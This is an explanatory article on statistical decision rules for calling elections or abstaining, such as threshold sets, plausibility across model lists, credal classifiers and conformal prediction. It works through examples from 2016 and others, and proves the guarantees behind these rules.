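1. Fix the evidence. Given that evidence, the chance that the set omits the winner is the sum of π(y) over all candidates whose π(y) is α or less.
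2. Since α is below A, the second-smallest positive probability is greater than α. At most one candidate with any chance of winning can therefore be missing from the set.
3. That candidate's probability is α or less, so the whole sum is α or less.
4. This is true whatever the evidence turns out to be, so it is also true on average over the evidence. That average is P(π(Y) ≤ α).

With two candidates who both have some chance of winning, the second-smallest probability is the favourite's. It is at least one half, so the guarantee covers any α below one half.

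Step 3 proves more than the proposition claims, because it bounds the chance of error for each body of evidence separately, as well as on average across contests. A forecaster who trusts the model can therefore say that a particular call has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. That trust is necessary because the bound is calculated from the model's own probabilities.

### The 2016 forecasts at the 5% level

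Crane and Martin apply α = 0.05 to the four probabilities they quote for 2016.

| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.72 | 0.28 | {C, T} | No call |
| New York Times | 0.91 | 0.09 | {C, T} | No call |
| Huffington Post | 0.98 | 0.02 | {C} | Wrong call |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 0.99 | 0.01 | {C} | Wrong call |

Using the Times's final figure of 85% doesn't change the result, since Trump's chance is above 5% in both cases. Using Wang's 93% changes the Princeton row from a call to an abstention, because Trump then has a 7% chance and stays in the set.

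The rule would have kept two of the four forecasters from naming the wrong winner, the two that had published the most doubt. Crane and Martin admit that it would not have stopped the other two, and they blame those forecasters' models. A stricter level wouldn't reliably have helped. At α = 0.01, the Huffington Post would have abstained, but Princeton's 0.01 for Trump lies exactly on the threshold, so whether it abstained would have depended on how the site rounded.

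### A poll with 470 for Trump

To show the rule at work, Crane and Martin build a small model of a single poll. Let s be Trump's share of the sample. The model gives his probability of winning as

π(T) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(s − 0.5))),

an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the poll is tied. The constant λ sets how quickly the probability rises as his share grows, and they choose λ = 10.

Suppose 470 of 1,000 people support Trump and 530 support Clinton. Then s − 0.5 is −0.03, so

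π(T) = 1/(1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.426

and Clinton's probability is 0.574. Both are far above 0.05, so the set is {C, T} and the forecaster makes no call. The same split gave z = 1.90 in the test of who is ahead, which was enough for a call at the 5% directional cut-off, but that test asked only who leads on the day of the poll. Crane and Martin's point is that a margin of error of about 3% gives people the impression of a significant lead when the race is too close to predict.

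That point is reasonable, but λ = 10 is a strange choice for making it. At level α, the model leads to a call only if the leading candidate's share is at least

0.5 + (1/λ) × ln((1 − α)/α).

For α = 0.05 and λ = 10, this is 0.5 + 2.944/10, or 79.4%. A race at 79 to 21 is easy to call without a statistical rule. The choice of λ = 10 also conflicts with the paper's own reason for a large λ, which is that a candidate with 60% in a reasonably informative poll ought to have a win probability close to 1. With λ = 10, that candidate gets 0.73.

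Larger values do better. The second column of the table below shows roughly how large the poll's error would have to be to produce each curve, if the error in a candidate's share followed a normal distribution. For comparison, random sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points in a poll of 1,000.

| λ | Implied standard deviation of poll error | Win probability at 60% support | Clinton's probability at 53% support | Support needed for a call at α = 0.05 |
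|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 0.73 | 0.57 | 79.4% |
| 30 | 5.7 points | 0.95 | 0.71 | 59.8% |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 0.99 | 0.82 | 55.9% |
| 100 | 1.7 points | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 52.9% |

With any λ between about 30 and 98, a candidate at 60% has at least a 0.95 chance of winning, and the forecaster still withholds the call at 53%. Crane and Martin's verdict on this poll therefore holds under a more sensible choice of λ. Another weakness of the model is that its formula doesn't include the sample size. Polls of 100 and 100,000 people with the same shares give the same probabilities unless the forecaster adjusts λ for the sample size.

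### Slack in the guarantee

The threshold rule usually errs much less often than its level α allows, because α is the highest chance of error allowed on any one call, and most calls are safer. In the poll model, Crane and Martin treat every possible value of X as equally likely, so a 90–10 poll is as common as a 50–50 one. Under this generous assumption, with λ = 10 and α = 0.05, the forecaster calls 41% of races and makes a wrong call in 0.9% of all races, well below the 5% limit.

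A forecaster who cares only about the overall limit can make more calls by letting the overall error rate rise to α. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) find the rule that makes the sets as small as possible on average while keeping the overall chance of omitting the true outcome at α. The rule again keeps every outcome whose probability is above a threshold, but the threshold is now set so that π(Y), the probability given to the eventual winner, falls below it in a share α of cases. In the poll model, this threshold is about 0.23. The forecaster would make a call once a candidate reached 62% support, would call 75% of races instead of 41%, and would still make a wrong call in only 5% of all races.

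Some of those calls have a 23% chance of being wrong, but the safe races offset them in the average. An overall limit also allows a rule to miss every case of a rare outcome. If incumbents win 95% of races, a forecaster who always calls the race for the incumbent meets a 5% limit but misses every upset. For this reason, Sadinle and colleagues also work out a version with a separate error limit for each outcome. For elections, the stricter threshold of α seems preferable, because readers judge a presidential call by itself and not as one of a hundred.

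### Where the rule breaks

Suppose four candidates have probabilities of winning of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03. At α = 0.05, the rule drops the last three, because each has less than a 5% chance. Only the favourite remains, so the forecaster makes a call. But the chance that one of the other three wins is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03, or 9%, which is nearly twice α.

The lottery objection now points to an arithmetic error, because each exclusion is safe by itself but the risks add up. The problem gets worse with more candidates. If the favourite has a 24% chance and 19 others have 4% each, the rule calls the race for someone who will probably lose. The rule can also leave the set empty, as it probably would if a forecaster applied it to the exact number of electoral votes and found every total below 5%.

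Proposition 2 doesn't cover these cases. With probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, the second smallest is 0.03, so A is at most 0.03 and the guarantee doesn't reach α = 0.05. Step 2 of the proof fails because the set omits three candidates with a real chance instead of one. The rule may still be valid overall, because validity is an average over all possible evidence. If the four-way pattern came up in half of all contests and the rule made no exclusions in the others, the overall error would be 4.5%, which is within the limit. But a call based on those four probabilities would still have a 9% chance of being wrong.

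The weakness hardly matters for the 2016 general election. Crane and Martin leave out Gary Johnson, Jill Stein and other minor candidates because every conceivable model gave them a negligible chance, and they acknowledge that this is an inference. If the minor candidates' chances add up to ε, leaving them out raises the bound on error from α to α + ε, which matters little when ε is tiny. In a crowded primary, the minor candidates' combined chance may be too large to ignore.

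### Adding up to 95%

The fix is to limit the combined probability of the outcomes left out. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of rules that predict a set of outcomes, describes how. The forecaster ranks the outcomes from most to least likely, then adds them to the set in that order until their probabilities total at least 1 − α.

The bound follows because the probabilities of the outcomes in the set total at least 1 − α, so the chance that the set leaves out the winner, given the evidence, is at most α. This holds for any number of outcomes and any α, without the restriction in Proposition 2, and the set is never empty. The set is also as small as possible, because if the k most likely outcomes total less than 1 − α, so does every other group of k.

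In the four-candidate example, the favourite's win probability of 0.91 is below 0.95. Adding a second candidate gives 0.94 and adding a third gives 0.97, so the set has three members and the forecaster makes no call. The other three candidates are tied, so the choice of which one to leave out is arbitrary. Listing all four would be fairer and keep the guarantee. With two candidates, the repaired rule is the same as the original, so the results for 2016 don't change.

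The repaired rule makes the same calls as Chow's rule with a/w equal to α, in a field of any size. Its set has a single member exactly when the favourite's probability is at least 1 − α, which is also when Chow's rule makes a call. When there is no call, the set also lists who is still in contention.

The original threshold set also minimizes an expected penalty, but a different one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for leaving out the winner and λ for each name on the list (this λ is not the constant in the poll model). Leaving out candidate y adds π(y) to the expected penalty and listing y adds λ, so the best list contains every candidate whose probability is at least λ. Chzhen and colleagues credit this version to Thien Ha's work in the 1990s. Ha's *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (1997) tested it on handwritten digits, where it gave a better trade-off between errors and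 list length than two rules of thumb. The rule avoided empty sets by naming the most likely digit whenever none passed the threshold. A penalty per name makes sense if somebody must check each possibility, as a doctor might with a list of diseases. It suits election calls less well, because dropping three long shots removes 3λ in penalties even when together they have a 9% chance of winning.

The repaired rule can produce long lists. When Chzhen and colleagues tried it on photographs that a neural network had to sort into 1,000 categories, a low error limit led to lists of far more than ten categories on average. They measured errors category by category, because nobody can observe the chance of error for a single photograph. Many categories exceeded the limit because the network's probabilities weren't accurate enough. Adjusting the network's confidence on separate data helped, but about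 90% of the categories stayed within the limit only when the rule also required a total somewhat higher than 1 − α.

Inaccurate probabilities also undermine Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that the rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. An election forecaster who knew which party's support the polls tend to overstate could require a higher win probability before calling a race for that party.

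## Allowing for doubt about the model

A 5% threshold limits the chance of a wrong call to 5% only if the win probabilities are accurate, and two reasonable people can get very different probabilities from the same poll. Take again the poll of 1,000 people in which 470 chose Trump and 530 chose Clinton. If random sampling is the only source of error, Trump's share has a standard deviation of √(0.47 × 0.53/1000), or 1.58 points. He is 3 points short of half, or 1.90 standard deviations. If we treat every true level of support as equally likely before the poll, he has about a 3% chance of actually being ahead. A forecaster who takes that figure as Trump's chance of winning calls the race for Clinton at α = 0.05.

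If polls are typically twice as far off as sampling error implies, the same 3 points are only 0.95 standard deviations. Trump's chance is then about 17%, and the forecaster makes no call. Even a total error 16% larger than the sampling error would raise his chance above 5%, which is enough to prevent a call.

### Errors that a larger sample doesn't remove

The difference between the two calculations is non-sampling error. *Survey Statistics* (2026) lists its main sources: voters the pollster can't reach, people who don't respond, inaccurate answers, and faults in the model that turns answers into an estimate. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* adds voters who decide late and wrong guesses about who will vote.

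A common allowance for doubt about the model is to double the reported margin of error. The practice comes from work by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, who compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level contests between 1998 and 2014. According to *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026), the typical error was about twice what the reported margins implied. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* makes a similar comparison for 10,443 polls up to 2025. About 23% of them missed the final lead by more than their theoretical margin of error, when only 5% should have.

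If errors followed a normal distribution and were exactly twice the theoretical size, about 33% of polls would miss by that much. The 23% figure therefore suggests a multiplier closer to 1.6, plus some very large misses. With a multiplier of 1.6, Trump has about a 12% chance in the example, so the forecaster still makes no call.

For other kinds of survey, doubling the margin can still leave it far too small. *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* quotes Raphael Nishimura's point that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than huge samples of volunteers, despite their larger reported margins. A volunteer poll of 100,000 people would have a nominal margin of 0.3 points, and even if that were doubled to 0.6, almost any lead would look decisive.

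### Taking the highest probability on the list

A forecaster who can't say which error model is right doesn't have to pick one. Crane and Martin propose the following procedure.

1. List every model that the forecaster cannot rule out.
2. Work out each candidate's chance of winning under each model.
3. Take the highest chance that each candidate receives anywhere on the list. This is the candidate's plausibility.
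4. Drop a candidate only if that plausibility is α or less, and make a call if one candidate remains.

With the two error models above, the calculation looks like this.

| | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Error doubled | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Plausibility (highest) | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Lower probability (lowest) | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Trump's plausibility is above 0.05, so he stays in the set and the rule makes no call. If π_P(y) is the chance that model P gives candidate y, then y's plausibility, or upper probability, is the maximum of π_P(y) over all the models on the list, and y's lower probability is the minimum. (For an infinite list, these are the supremum and infimum.) In a two-candidate race, Clinton's lower probability is 1 minus Trump's plausibility.

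Plausibilities can add up to more than 1, here 1.14, because the two maximums may come from different models. The gap between a candidate's upper and lower probability, here 0.14, measures how much the models disagree. The statistician Arthur Dempster called this gap a "don't know" probability.

Crane and Martin also explain the lower probability as a betting price. Someone who trusts the list but no single model on it would pay up to 83 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Clinton wins, since that price is fair or better under every model. The same person would pay up to 3 cents for a Trump ticket. If Clinton tickets cost 90 cents and Trump tickets cost 10, they buy neither.

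### The bound holds for every model on the list

**Proposition 3.** Suppose P(π_P(Y) ≤ α) ≤ α for every model P on the list. Then the set of candidates with plausibility above α leaves out the winner with probability at most α, whichever model on the list is true.

Crane and Martin state this without a proof, but it needs only three steps.

1. Choose any model P on the list. A candidate's plausibility is the maximum over the list, so it is at least π_P(y).
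2. If the set leaves out the winner Y, then Y's plausibility is α or less, and so π_P(Y) is also α or less.
3. Under P, the event π_P(Y) ≤ α has probability at most α. The set can leave out the winner only when that event happens, so P gives an error a probability of at most α. The choice of P was arbitrary, so the same holds for every model on the list.

When there are two candidates and both have some chance, the condition holds for any α below one half. The bound then also applies to each call separately, because the excluded candidate's chance is at most α under every model on the list.

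In a larger field, several small plausibilities can again add up to a large risk. The forecaster should add the chances of the excluded candidates within each model, then take the highest total. Suppose the favourite has a 95% chance under two models, while the other two candidates have 4% and 1% under one model and 1% and 4% under the other. Each of these two has a plausibility of 4%, for a total of 8%, but their combined chance is only 5% under either model, so the forecaster can call the favourite at α = 0.05. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly requires a prediction set to reach its target coverage under every distribution on a list. It also shows that shortening the list never makes the best set larger on average, as long as the true distribution stays on the list.

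### One hundred silent voters

Crane and Martin apply the method to a poll of 1,000 people in which 475 support Clinton, 425 support Trump and 100 don't respond. The usual approach drops the 100, which amounts to assuming they would split like everyone else. Crane and Martin see no justification for this assumption, since these people have behaved differently by not answering. In 2016, some commentators suspected a "hidden" Trump vote, and others suspected a hidden Clinton vote.

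The extreme cases give all 100 to one candidate. Trump's share is then 425/1000, or 42.5%, at the lowest and 525/1000, or 52.5%, at the highest. Putting these shares into the S-shaped curve from before, with λ = 10, gives

highest chance for Trump = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.562

lowest chance for Trump = 1/(1 + e^(0.75)) ≈ 0.321.

Clinton's plausibility is 1 − 0.321, or 0.679, and her lower probability is 1 − 0.562, or 0.438. The two candidates' lower probabilities, 0.438 and 0.321, leave 0.241 for "don't know". Every other way of dividing the silent voters gives Trump a chance between 0.321 and 0.562, so the forecaster needs to calculate only those two extremes. Both candidates' plausibilities are far above 0.05, so the forecaster makes no call.

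In this example, the forecaster would withhold a call even without the silent voters. Dropping them gives Clinton 0.570 and Trump 0.430, which is still too close to call, as almost any race is when λ = 10. A steeper curve makes the effect of the silent voters easier to see.

| Where the 100 go | Trump's share | His chance, λ = 10 | His chance, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Clinton | 42.5% | 0.321 | 0.023 |
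| Split like the rest | 47.2% | 0.430 | 0.200 |
| All to Trump | 52.5% | 0.562 | 0.777 |

With λ = 50, which corresponds to a typical poll error of 3.4 points, the remainder grows to about 0.75, so the forecaster knows very little about who will win even though 90% of the sample answered. With 100 people silent, the forecaster could call the race for Clinton at α = 0.05 only if she led by at least 559 to 341.

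### Averaging the models instead

Most statisticians who work with several models average them. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave the observed data, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The forecast is the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

The two methods can disagree. On 24 October 2016 Silver put Clinton's chance at 85% and said that other assumptions would raise it to between 90% and 99.8%. Weighting the 85% and 99.8% models equally gives Trump an average chance of 7.6%, so the forecaster makes no call at α = 0.05. If the 85% model gets less than about 32% of the weight, Trump's average falls below 5% and the forecaster calls the race for Clinton. Trump's plausibility is 15% whatever the weights, so a forecaster using plausibility still makes no call.

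Crane and Martin criticize Silver for publishing a number that didn't reflect this range. That is a fair complaint about how he communicated his doubt, but the 85% was already the most cautious figure in the range. Applying the 5% threshold to it gives the same prediction set as the plausibilities do.

The advantage of averaging is that a model hardly anyone believes has little influence, whereas the same model on a plausibility list can block a call by itself. If the weights are right, the average is the forecaster's probability, and the forecaster can apply Chow's rule to it. But the right weights are hard to find. Presidential elections are too rare to show which model deserves more weight, and the poll contains no information about how the 100 silent voters would vote. Both extreme models therefore fit the poll equally well, and the forecaster's weights stay where they started.

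Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, tested how well model averaging predicts when the answer depends on the models' prior weights. They predicted which plots of an Alpine valley contained marmot burrows, using altitude, slope and four other features. Including or leaving out each feature gives 64 possible models. The more likely answer changed with the prior weights on 2% to 8% of the test plots, depending on the amount of training data. Averaging with equal prior weights was right on about 60% of those plots and on more than 90% of the rest.

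Fewer than 5% of plots had a burrow, so a forecaster could match the 90% by always answering "no burrow". Even so, 60% is not much better than tossing a coin. Corani and Mignatti add that the doubtful cases are hard to identify from the averaged probabilities alone, so abstaining whenever the average is close to 50% wouldn't reliably catch them.

### How credal classifiers drop an outcome

The method that picked out the doubtful plots is a credal classifier, a program that works from a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and may return more than one answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early example, Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier, which starts from many prior distributions instead of one and updates each on the same data.

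A credal classifier compares outcomes with one another rather than with a threshold such as α. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes three standard rules for making this comparison.

- Interval dominance drops an outcome if its highest probability is below some other outcome's lowest.
- Maximality drops an outcome if some other outcome beats it under every model.
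- E-admissibility keeps only outcomes that come first under at least one model, where weighted averages of the listed models also count as models.

An invented primary with four candidates and two models shows how far the rules can differ.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 28% | 8% | 24% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 22% | 58% | 12% |

Interval dominance keeps all four candidates, because the highest minimum is B's 22% and every candidate's maximum is above that. Maximality drops D, who trails B under both models. E-admissibility also drops B, who does not come first under either model or any average of the two, leaving {A, C}.

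Corani and Mignatti prove that interval dominance and maximality agree when there are only two outcomes. Both rules then call the race if every model gives the same candidate more than a 50% chance. This is much weaker than a 5% limit on errors, because it allows for doubt about the model but not for the chance that the less likely candidate wins. If Clinton's chance ranged from 51% to 60% across the models, a credal classifier would call the race for her, even though every model gave Trump at least 40%. It would also have called the race for her given Silver's October range.

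Manchingal and colleagues also give a version that scores a correct call 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong call −κ. The program then makes a call only when the lower probability of its answer is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.95 when κ = 19. In a two-candidate race, the 0.95 threshold gives exactly the plausibility rule at α = 0.05, and it amounts to applying Chow's rule to the least favourable model on the list.

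The researchers applied interval dominance to language models. They trained five variants of each model on the same material with different settings and treated the five as the credal set. On multiple-choice questions, the program committed to one answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the supporting evidence in one of the tests, the program committed to one answer 65% to 71% of the time, down from 87% to 92%.

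On multiple-choice questions, averaging the same five variants and setting a threshold to match the call rate gave about the same accuracy as keeping the variants separate. Keeping them separate helped mostly when conditions changed. With separate variants, one model's call rate on free-text questions about a passage fell from 47.6% to 3.6% after the researchers swapped in the wrong passage. Averaging, with the threshold set on the correct passages, still led the model to answer more than twice as many of the questions with wrong passages.

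A forecaster who abstains could also tell readers why. The method in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) gives two separate reasons for abstaining, too much chance variation and too much doubt about the model. An election forecaster could likewise distinguish a race that every model predicts will be close from one for which the models give conflicting forecasts.

### Who draws up the list

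Two forecasters with different lists of models can reach different verdicts from the same poll, so the method still requires a subjective choice, now of which models to list. Crane and Martin reply that the forecaster at least has to state the list, whereas the common practice is to try several models and report one. Stating the list lets others criticize the choice but doesn't make it correct.

A fixed rule can leave the forecaster with less to choose. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, keep every model whose likelihood, the probability it gave to the observed data, is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. For the poll with 470 for Trump, a fraction of 15% keeps every true level of support from about 44% to just over 50%. More data would narrow the range. Somebody still has to choose the fraction, and *Efficient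 Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to construct these sets. The rule also cannot shorten a list of assumptions about silent voters, since they all fit the data equally well.

Another option is to ask several experts and keep the whole range of their answers. Corani and Mignatti asked three people who knew the marmots how likely slope was to belong in the model. One said 50%, another 70% to 95%, and the third 5% to 10%. The full range of 5% to 95% shows how sharply they disagreed, whereas its midpoint of 50% would look like mild indifference. The range was narrow for features on which the experts roughly agreed, and the classifier built from the experts' ranges abstained much less often than one built on the assumption of near-total ignorance about every feature.

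### When the list is too long

Adding models to the list raises the plausibilities, so the rule makes fewer calls. Non-response can make this effect extreme, because far more than 10% of people ignore real pollsters. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examine a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters phoned more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who had decided, 54.4% preferred Trump to Joe Biden.

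| Assumption about the people who didn't respond | Estimate of Trump's support |
|---|---|
| They resemble those who did | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| Nothing is known about them | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

The 2.5 is a conventional 95% margin, while the other three figures are worst-case typical errors. The comparable figure in the first row would be 1.3, so the contrast is larger than it looks. A forecaster who refuses to assume anything about non-respondents will never call a result, and interviewing more people at the same response rate wouldn't help.

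But forecasters know roughly how large polling errors tend to be. According to *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, 95% of general-election polls since 1998 have come within about 13 points of the final lead, or 6.5 points on one candidate's share. An error of 49 points is not a serious possibility for a poll of this kind, so a list that allows for one is too long.

The same calculation can show what a forecaster must assume to make a call. Ignoring sampling error, Trump's lead in the Times/Siena poll holds only if his support was less than about 4.5 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. A forecaster who can defend that limit can say Trump was ahead. Dominitz and Manski's last assumption goes beyond that limit, on the theory that supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to respond. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season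 and beyond* (2024) suggests the opposite bias, with Trump's supporters somewhat less willing to take part. If non-respondents were 0 to 10 points more favourable to him, the estimate would be about 59%. A forecaster who finds both explanations credible should put both on the list and make no call.

### When the truth is not on the list

The bound in Proposition 3 covers the listed models and any weighted average of them, since if each model gives an error a probability of at most α, so does their average. It does not cover other models that the forecaster left out. But if the true model's probability for every event is within ε of some listed model's, the chance of error is at most α + ε.

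A list of models that share a mistake is more dangerous. Manchingal and colleagues used five variants with the same underlying language model and training material. The variants' probability ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of answers. Most of the failures were among the most confident answers, which are the ones that lead to calls, and there the variants agreed with one another slightly too much. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five variants cover too little of the plausible range.

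Wang later recalculated Princeton's 2016 forecast with a much larger correlated polling error, which gave Clinton a 68% chance. If he had listed that setting alongside the one he used, Trump's plausibility would have been at least 32%, and the rule would have withheld the call. Adding ten models with a correlated error below one point instead would not have prevented the wrong call.

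## Setting the rule from past cases

A list of models protects a forecaster only if at least one of them is roughly right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, doesn't have that requirement. The forecaster checks how badly a single model misjudged past races, and uses that record to set how low a candidate's probability must be to rule the candidate out. If the next race is like the past ones, the resulting bound on the chance of error holds even if the model is poor.

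### Scoring old races

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It divides the past cases into two groups. For an election, it works as follows.

1. Fit the model on the first group of past races.
2. Give each race in the second group a score, which is 1 minus the model's probability for the candidate who won. A high score means that the model gave the winner little chance.
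3. For each candidate in the new race, work out the score that the race would get if that candidate won.
4. Turn that score into a p-value. If the second group has n races, candidate y's p-value is

   p(y) = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as y's) / (n + 1).

5. Drop every candidate whose p-value is α or less, and make a call if one candidate remains.

Suppose the second group has 19 two-candidate races, and the model gave the eventual winners these probabilities, from lowest to highest: 12%, 35%, 48%, 56%, 61%, 66%, 70%, 74%, 78%, 81%, 84%, 87%, 90%, 92%, 94%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%. The table applies the rule to two new races at α = 0.05.

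| New race | Model's probability | Past winners with that probability or less | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, favourite | 93% | 14 | 15/20 = 0.75 | Keep |
| First, underdog | 7% | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Drop |
| Second, favourite | 85% | 11 | 12/20 = 0.60 | Keep |
| Second, underdog | 15% | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Keep |

The forecaster calls the first race and abstains in the second. At this level, the rule drops a candidate only if the model gives that candidate a probability below 12%, the lowest it gave any past winner. This cut-off in effect replaces Crane and Martin's 5%. At α = 0.10 the cut-off rises to 35%, the second-lowest probability given to a past winner, so with a record this short, a single race can change the rule a lot.

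Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's rule also sets its cut-off so that the probability forecast for the actual winner falls below it in a share α of cases. Conformal prediction estimates this cut-off from past cases. The extra 1 in the top and bottom of the fraction corrects for the limited number of past cases.

### Why the bound holds

The guarantee requires the past races and the new one to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define this as every order of the cases being equally likely. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. Suppose there is a 1/8 chance of no upset in either of two districts, a 1/8 chance of upsets in both, a 3/8 chance of an upset in only the first, and a 3/8 chance of an upset in only the second. The districts are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities the same, even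 though an upset in one makes an upset in the other less likely.

The proof is an argument about ranks.

1. The forecaster fixed the model before scoring any of these races, so every race gets its score by the same calculation. If the n + 1 races are exchangeable, so are their scores.
2. Rank the scores from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new race is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
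3. The true winner's p-value is the new race's rank divided by n + 1.
4. That p-value is α or less only if the rank is at most α(n + 1). No more than α(n + 1) of the n + 1 equally likely ranks satisfy this, so the probability is at most α.
5. The set leaves out the winner exactly when the winner's p-value is α or less, so the chance of error is at most α.

Ties only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds. In the example, the rule makes an error only if the next winner had a lower probability than all 19 past winners. Each of the 20 races is equally likely to be the biggest upset, so the chance of an error is at most 1/20.

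The proof does not require accurate probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a bad model makes the sets useless, but they remain valid. If the model assigned the two candidates' probabilities at random, the cut-off set from the record would be about 5%. The forecaster would then call about one race in ten and get half of those calls wrong, like the coin-tossing forecaster described earlier.

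The 5% is also an average over all the records the forecaster might have had. If the races are independent, there is a 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, chance that none of the 19 past winners falls in the lowest tenth of the probabilities that winners receive. The cut-off is then too high, and the rule's long-run error is above 10%.

The bound also does not apply to each kind of race separately. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score used here tends to produce too many errors in hard cases and too few in easy ones. They describe an alternative score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely outcome down to the one that happened. Using it is like the earlier rule of listing outcomes until their probabilities total 95%, except that the record now determines the total.

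### How many past races a call takes

With n past races, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a forecaster needs at least 1/α − 1 past races to rule anyone out at level α.

| Level α | Past races needed before any call is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |

With 18 races, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so at α = 0.05 the forecaster would have to abstain even if one candidate led by 40 points.

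This is a serious obstacle for presidential forecasts, because only 19 elections took place from 1948 to 2020. A forecaster calling the 2024 race at the 5% level would have needed to score all 19, leaving none to fit the model. Full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also explain, avoids setting races aside. It adds the new race to the data with each candidate in turn as the supposed winner, and refits the model each time. But it still needs 19 past races, and few people would accept that the polls of 1948 and 2024 are exchangeable.

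### The p-value as a plausibility

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, read the conformal p-value as a plausibility. These plausibilities come from the record of past cases, whereas those in Martin's 2017 paper with Crane came from a list of models. The plausibility of a group of candidates is the highest plausibility of any candidate in it, and the lower probability of a claim is 1 minus the plausibility of its opposite.

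This needs an adjustment when the list of outcomes is finite. In the first race above, the favourite's lower probability is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, which is higher than its upper probability of 0.75. Cella and Martin (2022), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, fix the problem by raising the highest p-value to 1. The favourite's chance is then between 0.95 and 1, and the underdog's is between 0 and 0.05.

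The same change fills in empty sets, though not always in a way that suits elections. Suppose α is 0.10 and the two lowest probabilities for past winners were 55% and 80%. In a new 60–40 race, both candidates have p-values of 0.10 or less, so the original rule drops both. Cella and Martin's fix restores only the favourite, so the race is called. The guarantee still holds, because adding a name can't cause an error. But restoring both names is just as valid and seems wiser, since an empty set suggests that the race is unlike those in the record. Cella and Martin make a similar point about objects that may belong to a type nobody has listed.

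The method was fitted to half of a set of 214 glass fragments of the kind found at crime scenes, then used to predict the type of the rest. With α at 0.05, the conformal sets contained the true type 96% of the time and included 2.7 of the six types on average. Sets from a Bayesian regression averaged 1.7 types but contained the true one only 80% of the time. Inaccurate probabilities may not explain the whole shortfall, because the Bayesian sets excluded each improbable type separately, and the chances that an excluded type was the true one add up.

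### Can a single probability be valid?

Cella and Martin also argue that a forecaster who gives each outcome a single probability can't be valid. In 2020 they made this claim without a rigorous proof, and in 2022 they proved a version of it. Their definition of validity asks for much more than a 5% limit on errors. For every claim A about the outcome, it requires

P(the upper probability of A is at most α, and A is true) ≤ α,

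and this has to hold at every level α from 0 to 1, for any number of past cases, and for every exchangeable process that might be generating them. (A forecaster who gives single probabilities has equal upper and lower ones.) They call a stronger property "uniform validity", which is that the true outcome's own plausibility is α or less with probability at most α. The rank argument proves this one, and set coverage follows from it.

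The impossibility is easy to show for a two-candidate race. Suppose 19 past races looked alike and the favourite won every one. The forecaster now gives a single probability q that the favourite will win the next one.

- If q is below 1, say 0.97, consider a process in which favourites always win such races. The claim that the favourite will win is then always true, and the forecaster always gives it 0.97. At α = 0.97 this may happen at most 97% of the time, but it happens every time.
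- If q is 1, the underdog's probability is 0. Consider a process in which underdogs win one such race in 20, independently. The chance of 19 wins for the favourite followed by one for the underdog is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or 1.9%. At α = 0.01 this may happen at most 1% of the time.

No single number passes both tests, but the conformal range of 0.95 to 1 does. Cella and Martin's general proof works like the first case. It relies on there being a claim which the forecaster never rates as certain, or never rates as impossible, whatever the data. They derive the existence of such a claim from tightness, a technical condition that roughly prevents the forecaster's probabilities from drifting off to infinity.

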